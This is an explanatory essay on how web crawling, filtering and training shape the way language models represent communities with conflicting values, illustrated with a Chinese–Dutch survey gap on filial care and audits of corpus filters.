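# How web-scale training data represents communities with conflicting values

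## Web corpora, model training and what value pluralism means

Large language models write text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Developers first train them on a web-scale corpus, a dataset of billions of documents that come mostly from public web pages. The people who wrote those pages belong to many communities, meaning groups who share a language, place, faith, identity, politics or online forum, along with some norms. These communities disagree about what matters in life, and researchers disagree about what happens to these differences when one model learns from all the text. Some think the groups that write the most determine the model's outlook. Others think that the model keeps many outlooks, that minority views are lost during the initial training, or that later training determines the model's outlook regardless of what the web pages contained.

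People in China and the Netherlands differ widely on whether grown children have a duty to provide long-term care for their parents. Interviewers for the World Values Survey (2023), an international poll, asked 3,036 people in China in 2018; 62% agreed strongly that there is such a duty and another 36% agreed. In the Netherlands, 16% agree, according to a map of European survey results in the Institute for Family Studies' *Commitment to Family in Increasingly Post-Christian Europe*. Both figures are rough, since the Chinese one is a raw count of respondents and the Dutch one is second-hand, but better data are unlikely to close a gap of about 80 points. If a model learns from both Chinese and Dutch text and a user asks whether they ought to take in their ailing father, should it say yes, say no, lay out both positions, or first find out where the user lives?

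### From web pages to a base model

A corpus begins with software that visits web pages and stores their text. Developers then discard much of this text, often with a quality filter, which is a rule or classifier that decides which documents to keep. A community's text share is the fraction of the final corpus that it wrote. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, call the people behind the text "data subjects" and point out that many don't know they are contributing.

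Training on this corpus is pretraining, the first and largest stage. A program cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model reads a stretch of tokens and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program looks up which token actually came next, computes a penalty, and adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside it) so that the penalty would have been a little smaller. It repeats this across the corpus. The penalty is the cross-entropy loss:

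$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $T$ is the number of tokens, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ assigns to that token given the tokens before it. If the model assigns the true next token a probability of 0.9, the loss for that token is about 0.1, compared with about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01.

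The training loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily, which affects how a model represents communities that disagree. For example, a corpus might contain the words "looking after my parents is my" many times, followed by "duty" in 70% of cases and "choice" in the other 30%. A model that puts 99% on "duty" has an average loss of about 1.39 on that word. A model that puts 70% on "duty" and 30% on "choice" has a loss of about 0.61, the lowest possible. The loss rewards matching the frequencies in the text, so a model that always predicts the majority's word scores badly.

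Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) likewise argue in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* that if internet users often give a certain response to a question, cross-entropy pushes the model to give it about as often as they do. They present this as a limited analogy, because repeated passes over the same data can distort the frequencies and the surrounding text may contain a cue to which response is coming. A cue is anything in a prompt that indicates which community's text to continue. If the words before "looking after my parents" are about an ancestral shrine, the 70/30 split no longer applies. Another limit is that the frequencies measure text rather than people, so someone who posts a thousand times counts a thousand times as much as someone who posts once, and people who never post don't count at all. The formula also doesn't account for whether a sentence is true or its advice is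 good.

A base model is a model that has been pretrained but not trained any further. It continues whatever text it is given. Given the question about the ailing father, it may reply in the style of a forum post, or it may write more questions, because many web pages list questions together. Its replies will differ across a hundred runs.

### What post-training adds

Post-training covers the later stages of training, which turn a base model into a model that answers people. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect example prompts with good answers and train the model to predict those answers, typically with the same cross-entropy loss as in pretraining. The model learns to answer prompts, and it also learns whatever outlook the example answers share.

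In preference optimisation, an annotator compares two answers to the same prompt, say one that opens with the father's needs and one that opens by asking what the user can manage, and picks the better one. The training program then raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes an answer, a scorer gives it a number, and the program makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scorer can be a simple check, as when a maths problem has a known solution. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scorer is a reward model, a second model that has learned from people's ratings to predict how they would rate a new answer.

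Training a model to maximise a score has a different effect from training it to predict text. If one answer about the father scores 0.6 and another 0.5, the model earns the most reward by giving the first answer every time. It usually keeps giving the second some of the time because of an extra penalty for drifting too far from the earlier model. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) describes RLHF as aiming at people's average preferences and so smoothing over legitimate differences, though it grants that developers could in principle aggregate feedback in ways that preserve disagreement. Ziems and colleagues note that although annotators supply the judgments used for scoring, a project manager or client often decides which values those judgments should favour.

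### Values, preferences, opinions and factual beliefs

The Chinese and Dutch survey answers are opinions, which are views on one question. A value is a more basic and lasting view of what matters or is right, such as loyalty to family or personal independence, and people apply it to many questions. In *VALUEFLOW*, a system for steering models towards named values, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) distinguish values, the enduring priorities that explain why people choose as they do, from preferences, which may be only choices between two things in one setting. Factual beliefs differ from opinions, values and preferences because evidence can show them to be wrong.

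It is easy to mistake a disagreement about facts for one about values. The Netherlands has well-developed public care for older people, and the Dutch largely regard that care as the state's job. A Dutch respondent who denies that children have a duty to care for their aging parents may be as devoted to her own as anyone in China, but believe that trained nurses would look after them better. In a country without nursing homes, she might change her opinion without changing her values. Other disagreements would survive any amount of evidence. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) locates value conflict in cases where people differ partly over which facts matter and how. For example, two people may agree that a daughter would lose her career if she moved home to nurse her father, yet one thinks this weighs heavily against moving and the other doesn't see what it has to do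 with her duty.

This affects how much one can trust research on the subject. Surveys collect opinions and annotators supply preferences, while web pages mix both with everything else. Researchers have to infer the values a model expresses from one of these sources, and the inference can fail just as it would with the Dutch respondent.

### Value pluralism as a thesis in ethics

Value pluralism is the philosophical claim that there are several basic values, which can conflict and do not reduce to one. Its best-known advocate is the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who argued in *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) that "human goals are many, not all of them commensurable". The claim is about values themselves, so it is distinct from the fact that communities hold different values, which pollsters can document.

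Berlin argued against monism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Isaiah Berlin* breaks into three assumptions: every genuine question has exactly one true answer, there is a dependable way of finding it, and all the true answers fit together. Berlin rejected all three, the last most forcefully. He thought mercy and justice can clash even when nobody has misunderstood either. By calling values incommensurable, he seems to have meant that they share no common measure, so no general rule sets how much of one is worth how much of another, or always ranks one first.

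Elinor Mason's entry *Value Pluralism* (2006), in the same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, draws a distinction that narrows the dispute. Nearly everyone accepts that many different things are valuable, such as friendship and knowledge. Foundational pluralists also deny that these things get their worth from a single underlying value. On this account, G. E. Moore was a monist because he held that the many good things he recognised were all good through one shared property of goodness.

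A main argument for pluralism is based on the experience of regret. Suppose a woman rightly decides to stay with her sick father and turn down work abroad. She can still reasonably regret missing the work. Bernard Williams and Michael Stocker thought such cases showed a real conflict of values, since it would be odd to regret choosing more of a thing over less of the same thing. A monist like Moore could reply that she regrets losing a particular good, whatever makes it good, and I don't think that reply is obviously wrong.

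 Monism also has simplicity on its side, while pluralists owe an account of how anyone compares values that have nothing in common.

Pluralism also differs from relativism, the view that no value system is better founded than another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on pluralism, pluralism does not entail relativism. Berlin illustrated relativism with coffee: I like mine white, you like yours black, and there is nothing more to discuss. He said that pluralists can understand one another's values and relativists cannot. This contrast is unconvincing, according to the encyclopedia's entry on Berlin, because someone who likes white coffee can easily understand a taste for black. In *Moral pluralism*, Weinstock (1998) separates pluralism from relativism more firmly by arguing that pluralists accept rational constraints on what can count as a moral value. A pluralist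 can therefore hold that filial duty and independence are both real goods and that human sacrifice serves neither.

Disagreement between communities does not prove value pluralism. China and the Netherlands may disagree because one of them is mistaken, which is compatible with monism. If pluralism is true, even a person whom nobody disagrees with can face a conflict between values that no principle resolves.

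*The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that value pluralism is a problem for model training. Any single ordering of values, it claims, must weight them arbitrarily, waver between orderings, or leave some out, and written principles such as "be helpful and harmless" only postpone the problem until someone applies them. Sorensen and colleagues likewise concede that most of machine learning fits poorly with incommensurable values. But the argument proves less than it might seem to, because some pluralists deny that plural values must be incommensurable, and others accept that they are but insist that people can still choose rationally. Berlin favoured compromise case by case. These views are compatible with ranking two answers to one user's question, but not with treating the resulting scores as a universal scale of value.

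### What it means to represent a community

When people say that a model represents a community, or fails to, they may be talking about whether the community's text is in the corpus, whether the model portrays the community faithfully when someone asks about it, or whether the community's views affect what the model tells everyone else.

A small religious community whose members nurse their old people at home may seldom write online, while journalists have written about it at length. A model can then describe the community fluently, perhaps with misportrayal (describing it as outsiders see it instead of as its members do) or flattening (making it look more uniform than it is). Even so, the community's views may have no influence on the advice the model gives an unrelated user about caring for an ailing father. A large community can have millions of pages in the corpus and still have little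 influence on the model's answers after post-training. Counting documents shows only whether a community's text is present. To judge the portrayal, researchers need members' own testimony or survey answers, and to establish an effect on output, they need to compare models that differ in whether they learned from the community's text.

### Three kinds of pluralistic model

What should the model tell the user, then? Sorensen and colleagues define three aims that a developer might adopt.

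An Overton-pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. It is named after the Overton window, the political science term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. An answer counts as reasonable if suggestive but inconclusive evidence supports it or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. Developers may add restrictions for safety or other reasons. If asked about the father, such a model would present the arguments for and against a duty of care. The obvious danger is false balance, where a badly chosen range of answers makes a weak position look as credible as a strong one.

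Steerable pluralism means that the model faithfully adopts a given outlook on request, such as that of a culture or a school of thought. For example, a user could ask for a Confucian view and get one. Somebody still has to decide which outlooks the model offers, and a broad label like "Chinese" risks the flattening described above.

A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works, write this as

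$$P_M(y \mid x, g) \approx P_H(y \mid x, g)$$

where the left side is the model's probability of giving answer $y$ to question $x$ and the right side is the share of people in the reference group $g$ who give it. This is the aim that cross-entropy comes closest to serving, with the reservation that the loss tracks text and the definition concerns people. It suits simulated surveys better than advice, since a harmful opinion that many people hold will turn up as often as they hold it.

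Definitions of value pluralism can conflict. A model that always presents both sides does not reproduce the views of a population in which 98% take one side. Sorensen and colleagues doubt that one model can always satisfy every definition.

The choice of population matters as much as the choice of aim. In a pool of equal numbers of Chinese and Dutch respondents, about 57% would affirm the duty of care, a figure that describes neither country. A model could match that figure exactly while getting the two countries backwards, with 16% agreement when it answers as a Chinese respondent and 98% when it answers as a Dutch one. Wu and Bodhwani use invented groups to show that errors about one group can cancel errors about another, so a perfect match to the whole is not evidence of a match to the parts. General-purpose chatbots have users all over the world, and nobody has settled which population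 they should match.

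## How a community's text enters a corpus or is left out

Nobody chooses what share of a corpus a community will get. The share results from a series of steps that different people carry out for different reasons. Some members of the community write on the public web, a crawler (the page-collecting software) reaches part of what they wrote, and developers discard most of what the crawler brings back. The losses multiply:

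$$s_g = \frac{p_g\, w_g\, c_g\, f_g}{\sum_h p_h\, w_h\, c_h\, f_h}$$

Here $s_g$ is community $g$'s share of the text and $p_g$ is its share of the population. Its members write at a rate of $w_g$ per head, the crawler reaches their pages at rate $c_g$, and those pages pass the filters at rate $f_g$. The denominator sums the same product over all communities, so only relative rates matter.

Suppose a rural religious community makes up 10% of a population. Its members write half as much per person as everyone else, the crawler reaches their pages 70% as often, and those pages pass the filters half as often. Multiplying these factors gives the community a weight of 0.10 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.0175, compared with 0.90 for everyone else. The community's share of the corpus's text is therefore 0.0175 / (0.0175 + 0.90), or about 1.9%.

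The community loses four-fifths of its presence even though none of these invented rates is extreme. Fixing only the filter would raise its share to 3.7%. The formula also assumes that the losses are independent, which is doubtful because filters may be more likely to reject pages that few sites link to. Researchers have audited single steps, mostly for English text, so the evidence gives some idea of each rate but not of their combined effect on any real community.

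### Who writes on the public web

The International Telecommunication Union estimates that about 2.2 billion people were offline in 2025. Not everyone online publishes, and those who do are not representative of other internet users. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) reviews research on who writes the sources that developers value highly. The gender imbalance among Wikipedia's editors has persisted, and editors are also less likely to come from rural areas. A small number of them write most of the content. Developers have also used upvotes on the forum site Reddit to identify good web pages, and Reddit's users are mostly male, younger and liberal-leaning.

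Much of the web comes from organisations rather than individuals. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) covers 10.3 million English-language websites that have a page describing their creator, and about three-quarters of them belong to organisations. This matters for values in particular, because a church's site sets out its doctrine, while members who quietly disagree with it may have no site.

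*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) reports the server locations of 175,000 pages from C4, an English corpus that Google researchers built from a 2019 crawl. The United States hosted 51.3% of the pages. India hosted 3.4% as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria 0.03% as many, although India and Nigeria each have tens of millions of English speakers. These figures overstate the gap because a business in Lagos can rent server space in Virginia.

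Estimates of English's share of the web conflict. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) puts English at 49.5% of websites in August 2026, ahead of Spanish at 6.0% and German at 5.9%. The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (2026) also puts English at nearly half of all web addresses. But *www state of multilingualism*, from OBDILCI, an observatory of languages on the internet, estimates that only 20% of web pages are in English, 19% in Chinese and 3.8% in Hindi. Part of the gap comes from counting sites instead of pages, because one site can hold pages in many languages. But the World Bank's figure also counts individual addresses, so at least one of the estimates must be very inaccurate.

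OBDILCI's estimate for the million most visited sites may be more relevant to training data. On those sites, Chinese falls to 2.8% of pages and Hindi to 0.75%, so a crawler that concentrates on prominent sites would find much less of either language than the web contains. Smaller languages make up very little of the text anywhere online, and OBDILCI (2026) reports that indigenous and minority languages are scarcer there than even the most pessimistic forecasts suggested.

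Language is only a rough guide to community, of course. Nigerian Pentecostals and Californian atheists both write in English.

### Which pages the crawler visits

Developers who don't run crawlers of their own mostly rely on Common Crawl, a small California nonprofit that has archived web pages since 2008 and lets anyone download them. Baack (2024), in *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, interviewed its director and its main crawl engineer about how it selects pages. Since 2017 it has relied almost entirely on harmonic centrality, a measure of how closely links connect a domain (such as a newspaper's site) to the rest of the web:

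$$H(x) = \sum_{y \neq x} \frac{1}{d(y,x)}$$

Here $d(y,x)$ is the smallest number of links that lead from domain $y$ to domain $x$. A domain that links to $x$ directly adds 1 to the score, and a domain two links away adds ½. If three sites link to a parish's website and 60 others link to those three, the parish gets 33 points from them. A newspaper with 20,000 direct links gets at least 20,000. Common Crawl is more likely to visit a domain with a higher score, and it stores more of that domain's pages. But a single link from a famous site can help the parish a lot, because it puts the parish two links away from everything that links to the famous site.

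Common Crawl then adjusts the scores to favour pages that are new to it or that it hasn't visited for a while. Its February archive holds 2.1 billion pages from 37.1 million domains, but only 626 million of those pages, about 30%, had never appeared in an earlier crawl (Common Crawl, 2026).

In a longer report, *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, Baack concludes that this method makes the sites of "digitally marginalized communities" less likely to enter the archive. The inference is reasonable given how the score works, but Baack did not count any community's pages, so the size of the loss is unknown. However, Common Crawl says that highly ranked domains also tend to be underrepresented, because it avoids overloading servers and respects site owners' refusals.

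The crawler's location also affects which text it collects. Common Crawl runs its crawler from the United States, and multilingual sites tend to serve American visitors the English version of a page. The archive can therefore hold a bilingual community's pages in the language the community uses for outsiders.

Common Crawl has tried to correct the imbalance by asking volunteers for links to sites in other languages. By September 2025, it had added over 4,700 addresses from 67 people (Common Crawl, 2025). The crawler can follow links from these addresses, so the effort may bring in many more pages, but it is small compared with a monthly crawl of two billion pages.

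### Site owners who refuse crawlers

A site owner can refuse a crawler by naming it in robots.txt, a file that lists which crawlers may visit which pages. Compliance is voluntary, but Common Crawl complies. Baack reports that the New York Times and a growing number of other rights holders now block Common Crawl from most or all of their pages to keep AI companies from training on them. Facebook and other big social media platforms had blocked it long before. People who write mainly on Facebook are therefore largely missing from Common Crawl, whether or not they object to AI training.

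*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024), the best-known measurement of refusals to be crawled, found that within a single year, robots.txt restrictions had put about 5% of all the text in C4 off limits. Among the most actively maintained and important sources, the figure was 28%. Including sites whose terms of service restrict crawling brought the total to 45% of C4. These numbers are two years old and restrictions were increasing, so the current share is probably higher.

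A small community's share of a corpus can rise when other sites refuse crawlers. If everyone else used robots.txt to withhold a fifth of their text while the invented religious community kept its sites open, that community's text share would rise from 1.9% to about 2.4%. A community can also choose to stay out of a corpus. Lucy and colleagues point out that some creators don't want their work in training data because of copyright or because nobody asked them. In *Q2 2026 Update*, Skrenta (2026) reports that Common Crawl now keeps an opt-out registry and is helping to develop a common standard for stating such preferences. Text share alone doesn't show whether a community opted out or the crawler never found it.

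### Sorting pages by language

Developers next run a program that predicts each page's language, either to keep only English or to balance several languages. *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) tested eight popular programs on volunteer-labeled lines of web text in 109 languages and language varieties, and on five older test sets. No program did well on every kind of text, and the older tests, which use clean material such as Wikipedia, overstated accuracy on web pages for many languages.

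For many smaller languages, the only sizeable body of text available to train a language-identification program is religious, typically Bible translations. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues cite evidence that GlotLID, a widely used program of this kind, is biased towards selecting religious text when it sorts web pages. A developer who uses it may collect a language's scripture but miss its gossip and politics, and a model trained on the result could make the speakers look more devout than they are.

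Programs that detect English also make errors. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues used one to remove stray English lines from their data, but had to exempt Nigerian Pidgin, Shona and three other languages because it misclassified too many lines in those languages as English. Detectors also fail to recognize some English pages from Asia. When Lucy and colleagues simulated a filter that discards the pages scoring lowest for English, the detector CLD2 removed pages associated with Eastern Asia 2.4 times as often as pages associated with Northern Europe. Some of these pages mixed English with another language, and others scored low because they contained the names of local people, places and products.

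Common Crawl compiles its language statistics with CLD2, a program that recognises only 160 languages. Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%* (2026), an automatically generated and unchecked summary of those statistics, puts Gujarati at 0.0127% of pages in a 2026 crawl, although about 65 million people speak it natively. Some of that shortfall may be due to CLD2 misidentifying Gujarati pages.

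### Removing pages that contain banned words

C4's makers deleted every page containing any word on a public list of "dirty, naughty, obscene" words, originally compiled to keep a search engine's suggestions clean. Dodge and colleagues rebuilt the corpus without this step and found that it had removed about 30 million of 395 million pages. That is under 8% of the pages but 21% of the text, presumably because a longer page is more likely to contain a banned word.

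Most of the pages removed by C4's blocklist weren't pornographic. Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the deleted pages into 50 groups by vocabulary, and the largely sexual groups held only 31% of them. Other groups covered medicine, law and politics. Among words for identities, those for sexual orientations were the most likely to appear on a deleted page. The team read 50 deleted pages that mentioned "lesbian" and 50 that mentioned "gay", and found that 22% and 36% of them, respectively, were neither offensive nor sexual. Some discussed same-sex marriage. The blocklist therefore removed some text in which a community debates matters that affect it, although most of the sampled pages were the kind it was intended to remove.

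The team also estimated each page's dialect. The word list removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. The dialect classifier was trained on tweets, so its labels for web pages are approximate. African American English made up 0.07% of the finished corpus and would have made up only about 0.11% without the word list, so the list wasn't the main reason for its scarcity. Most of the loss must have happened before this filter, or the classifier must fail to recognise the dialect on ordinary web pages.

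### Scoring pages for quality

A quality classifier scores how closely a page resembles text that developers already consider good. For GPT-3, OpenAI used Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit as the good examples, and random Common Crawl pages as the contrast. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt this filter from OpenAI's description and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high-school newspapers. They could compare neighbourhoods this way because school newspapers publish roughly the same type of writing everywhere.

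Articles from richer, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher. Each effect was modest. A doubling of local home values was associated with a one-percentage-point rise in a school's average score, as was a 17-point rise in the share of adults with degrees. The combined effect is larger. By the study's estimates, a school in a fully urban county where 70% of adults have degrees would score about 12 points higher than one in a fully rural county where 20% do and homes cost a quarter as much. All the demographic factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools. Scores also tended to fall as a county's Republican vote share rose (a correlation of −0.33), but that figure doesn't control for wealth or rurality.

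Subject matter affected scores much more than a district's wealth did. Among opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the 2016 election scored 35 points higher than those about food. Using "I" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points. A student's account of helping to nurse a grandfather would lose more points for being personal than for coming from a poor district. People often express their values through such accounts, so a filter like this may reduce how many of them enter a corpus, even if it treats every district alike.

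News sites with poor records for factual reporting scored as high as reliable ones, so a high score doesn't indicate accuracy. Gururangan and colleagues had no access to OpenAI's actual filter or data, and they did not test whether the filter changes what a model writes.

Lucy and colleagues ran six quality filters and four English-language filters on one randomly chosen page from each of 10.3 million websites. They used the website creators' self-descriptions to see whose pages the filters favored or disfavored. For most of the filters, they simulated discarding the lowest-scoring 10% of pages and, separately, keeping only the highest-scoring 10%.

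The quality classifiers largely sorted pages by topic. Under the stricter policy, the GPT-3-style filter kept 27% of pages from news and media sites. Under the milder one, it discarded 33% of pages by home inspectors and 24% of those by realtors, compared with the 10% it would have discarded from each group if it had treated them all equally. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations did slightly worse with all five of the model-based quality filters. Religious sites often did well. For example, one English detector put 32% of pages by self-described Christians in its top tenth.

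Nearly every filter kept individuals' pages more often than organisations' pages, and a country's GDP was not significantly related to its pages' scores. Both results conflict with the usual view that filters favour the powerful. However, the study tested each filter separately. Developers apply several in a row, and the combined losses could look different.

### Harm filters compared with quality filters

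Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, compared seven filters on the same text. They took five samples of about 103,000 English pages each from an August 2024 crawl, found mentions of people listed in Wikidata (a public database linked to Wikipedia), and counted how many each filter removed. They used "post-colonial" for people from former colonies and for minorities such as African Americans.

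| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| HateBase word list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective toxicity classifier | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| fastText hate-speech classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check classifier | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
| Quality classifier, Wikipedia as model | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
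| Quality classifier, Reddit-linked pages as model | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

The five harm filters removed mentions of women at a higher rate than mentions of men of the same origin, except that Perspective treated post-colonial men and women alike. Pornography is part of the reason, since "pornographic actor" was the most frequent occupation among the Western women whose mentions these filters removed. Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that harm filters systematically worsen women's underrepresentation.

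The amounts in the table support that conclusion only weakly. Women account for 21.5% of mentions before any filtering. C4's word list lowers this to 21.2%, but the quality classifier modelled on Reddit-linked pages removes so many more mentions of men that women's share rises to 24.7%. Stranisci and Hardmeier set the quality filters aside because these filters remove little harmful text. That is a fair point about safety, but a developer who uses both kinds of filter could still end up with a larger share of mentions of women than the raw crawl had. The study also counts the people mentioned in the text, not the people who wrote it.

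Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on language models, up to early 2025, and found all these kinds of filter still in use in the most recent models. Google reports using both rules and classifiers to remove harmful or low-quality text for Gemma, and Alibaba's Qwen and the open model OLMo use toxicity classifiers. The examples used to train quality classifiers have changed more than the method. FineWeb-Edu, an open corpus from 2024, keeps pages that a classifier rates as educational. This probably favours some communities over others, but the four audits of older filters can't show which ones.

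### Duplicates and the weighting of sources

Developers also remove repeated text. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2024) found in *What's in My Big Data?* that about half the documents in RedPajama, an open corpus, were duplicates. Removing duplicates reduces the influence of widely copied text. A news agency's story that 500 papers reprint then counts once, and so does a prayer that 500 congregations put on their sites, even though the repetition showed how much it mattered to them.

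Developers also repeat text on purpose. More than 60% of documents in The Pile, another open corpus, are duplicates, mostly because its makers included favoured sources several times. Common Crawl supplied more than 80% of the tokens in GPT-3's corpus, according to Baack, but only 60% of the mixture used in training, according to Dodge and colleagues. The rest came from Reddit-linked pages, books and Wikipedia. On average, a token from these sources appeared in training more than two and a half times as often as one from Common Crawl.

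Suppose the developer in the invented example takes half the training mixture from Common Crawl and half from books and Wikipedia, where the religious community wrote 0.5% of the text. The community's final share would fall from 1.9% to 1.2%, even though no one removed any of its writing.

Text that makes up a large share of a corpus doesn't always express values. For example, the largest site in C4 is Google's patent archive, which includes some machine translations from other languages.

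### What developers disclose

Nearly all of this evidence comes from open corpora and from filters that researchers could rebuild. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI run their own crawlers, according to Baack, and leading companies increasingly decline to describe their pretraining data, citing competition. OpenAI disclosed nothing about GPT-4's data, and Meta disclosed nothing about Llama 2's. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's survey, the reports on Claude, GPT-4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2 mention no filtering of harmful pretraining text. The companies may well filter it anyway, but outsiders can't check how.

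Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required companies that release general-purpose AI models in the EU to publish a summary of their training content. For models already on the market by then, companies have until August 2027 to comply. In the European Commission's template, companies are asked to name the large public datasets they used, describe their crawlers, and list the top 10% of the domains they scraped, by amount of content. Smaller companies can list fewer.

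A national newspaper can appear on such a list, but nine in ten domains are not named, and a small community's sites are likely to be among them. The template also doesn't require companies to report what their quality filters removed or how heavily they weighted each source, so even a complete summary would leave most of the terms in the text-share formula unknown.

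## Why communities' values diverge and how far their text shows it

Even if a corpus included text from every community in proportion to its population, it would still contain conflicting advice about the ailing father. Some of the conflict would be over values and some over facts, and people don't always write what they believe.

### Where divergence comes from

People's material circumstances affect what they need from one another. In southern China, paddy rice needed irrigation channels that neighbours dug and repaired together, while northern families could grow wheat largely on their own. Some psychologists think this made southerners more dependent on others. But *Why globalization might be pushing cultures farther apart*, a post by a researcher whose team compares the two regions, reports that cultural differences within China are widening. This is hard to explain by farming, since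 fewer people in either region now farm.

Opposed interests can also lead people to value different things. On Reddit, volunteer moderators make and enforce each forum's rules, so they would lose power if members had more say. Weld, Zhang and Althoff (2022), in *What Makes Online Communities ‘Better’?*, had Reddit users rank nine values from most to least important. Ordinary members gave democracy, meaning their input into moderators' decisions, an average rank of 5.8, while moderators of the same forums ranked it lower, at 7.2. Self-interest may not fully explain the gap, because moderators also see abuse that members never see.

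Religions hand down commitments that people might not reach on their own. Jehovah's Witnesses refuse blood transfusions, even to save a life, because they believe the Bible forbids them. History matters too, since the church adopted this rule only in 1945.

Communities can also share values but weight them differently. A Dutch family and a Chinese family may both value loyalty and independence, and disagree only about which comes first when a father falls ill and they can't have both. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, analysed three sets of surveys, the largest covering about 85,000 people in 62 countries. They found more agreement than disagreement across countries about which values matter most. Values concerning autonomy, relatedness and competence ranked high almost everywhere, and only conformity seemed to be a value on which each culture has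 its own outlook.

Some apparent differences in values are really differences in factual belief. During the Covid-19 pandemic, for example, some people who refused to wear a mask may have cared about others' health but thought masks didn't work. *(Mis)alignment Between Stance Expressed in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys* (Joseph, Shugars and colleagues, 2021) classed Americans as anti-mask if they called masks ineffective or ignored advice to wear them. This category therefore mixes beliefs about masks with behavior.

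### Which disagreements would survive full information

If everyone knew all the relevant facts, the dispute over whether masks work would end, but people's interests would still conflict. A moderator who fully understood why members want a vote, for example, would still lose power if members got one. People's circumstances would also still differ, although this may lead them to different opinions rather than different values, as with the Dutch respondent who trusts public nurses to look after her parents.

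Religious disagreements are harder to classify. Whether God forbids transfusions is arguably a factual question, so complete knowledge would settle it. But nobody has evidence that both sides accept, so no information people can supply would resolve the disagreement.

Different weights would survive on most versions of value pluralism, though a monist could say that one side has them wrong.

Survey questions don't separate these cases well. For *PLURAL*, a dataset for training models on national values, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) sorted 59 groups of survey questions by the kind of belief they measure. They set aside 18 groups about people's habits or their perceptions of the world, such as whether elections are fair, and kept 41 about what people ought to do. Factual beliefs can still affect the answers to those 41.

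### How surveys measure values

The World Values Survey began in 1981. Its interviewers, mostly working face to face, give a standard questionnaire to a nationally representative sample in each country, typically at least 1,200 people. They ask, for example, how important religion is in a respondent's life and which qualities children should learn at home. The European Values Study does similar work in Europe, and researchers merge the two into the Integrated Values Survey. The 2017–2022 round of the merged survey covers 156,658 people in 92 countries, according to Agarwal and colleagues. *Cultural values*, a study of self-reported health, notes that interviewers find new respondents for each round. The data can therefore show change in a country but not in any particular person.

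The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel summarised the differences between countries with two dimensions. They used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds questions whose answers tend to rise and fall together and combines them into a single score. Ten questions go into the two scores:

- **Traditional versus secular-rational values.** Societies at the traditional end stress religion, deference to authority, national pride and ties between parents and children. Secular-rational societies put less weight on all of these.
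- **Survival versus self-expression values.** Societies at the survival end stress economic and physical security and have low levels of trust and tolerance. Self-expression goes with tolerance, equality, environmental protection and a wish to take part in decisions.

Care for an ailing father relates to both dimensions of this scheme. *The interplay of migration and cultural similarity between countries* lists parent–child ties under traditional values, and the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) describes the self-expression dimension as a measure of how far people plan their lives independently of obligations to kin. A country's two scores therefore give only a rough idea of how its people would answer a question about such care.

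The World Values Survey also holds that as societies become richer and better educated, later generations move towards secular and self-expression values. It calls this an "emancipatory moral progression", a value judgment that people with traditional values would dispute. Yet according to *Why globalization might be pushing cultures farther apart*, countries disagreed more in 2020 than in the 1980s, for instance about the morality of suicide. Both findings can be true if some countries moved much faster than others.

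### Variation within countries and between them

National averages hide a great deal of disagreement. Desmet, Ortuño-Ortin and Wacziarg (2016), in *Breakdowns of social consensus*, used the World Values Survey to measure how much of a country's cultural variation lies between its ethnic groups. They borrowed an index from population genetics, which one can write as

$$F_{ST} = \frac{H_{total} - H_{within}}{H_{total}}$$

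Here $H_{total}$ is the chance that two people drawn at random from the whole population give different answers, and $H_{within}$ is the average chance for two people from the same group. Their example is a country made up of Amhara and Oromo people. If two-thirds of each group think children should be obedient, the index is 0, because knowing someone's group doesn't help predict their view. If all the Amhara think so and none of the Oromo do, the index is 1.

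On average across real countries, only 1.2% of the variation lay between ethnic groups. The figure was higher in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa than in Western Europe and Latin America. These estimates are somewhat too low because careless answers add to the differences among individuals. The published version, *Culture, Ethnicity, and Diversity* (2017), covers 76 countries and adds that ethnicity is a statistically significant predictor of values, even though most variation is within groups.

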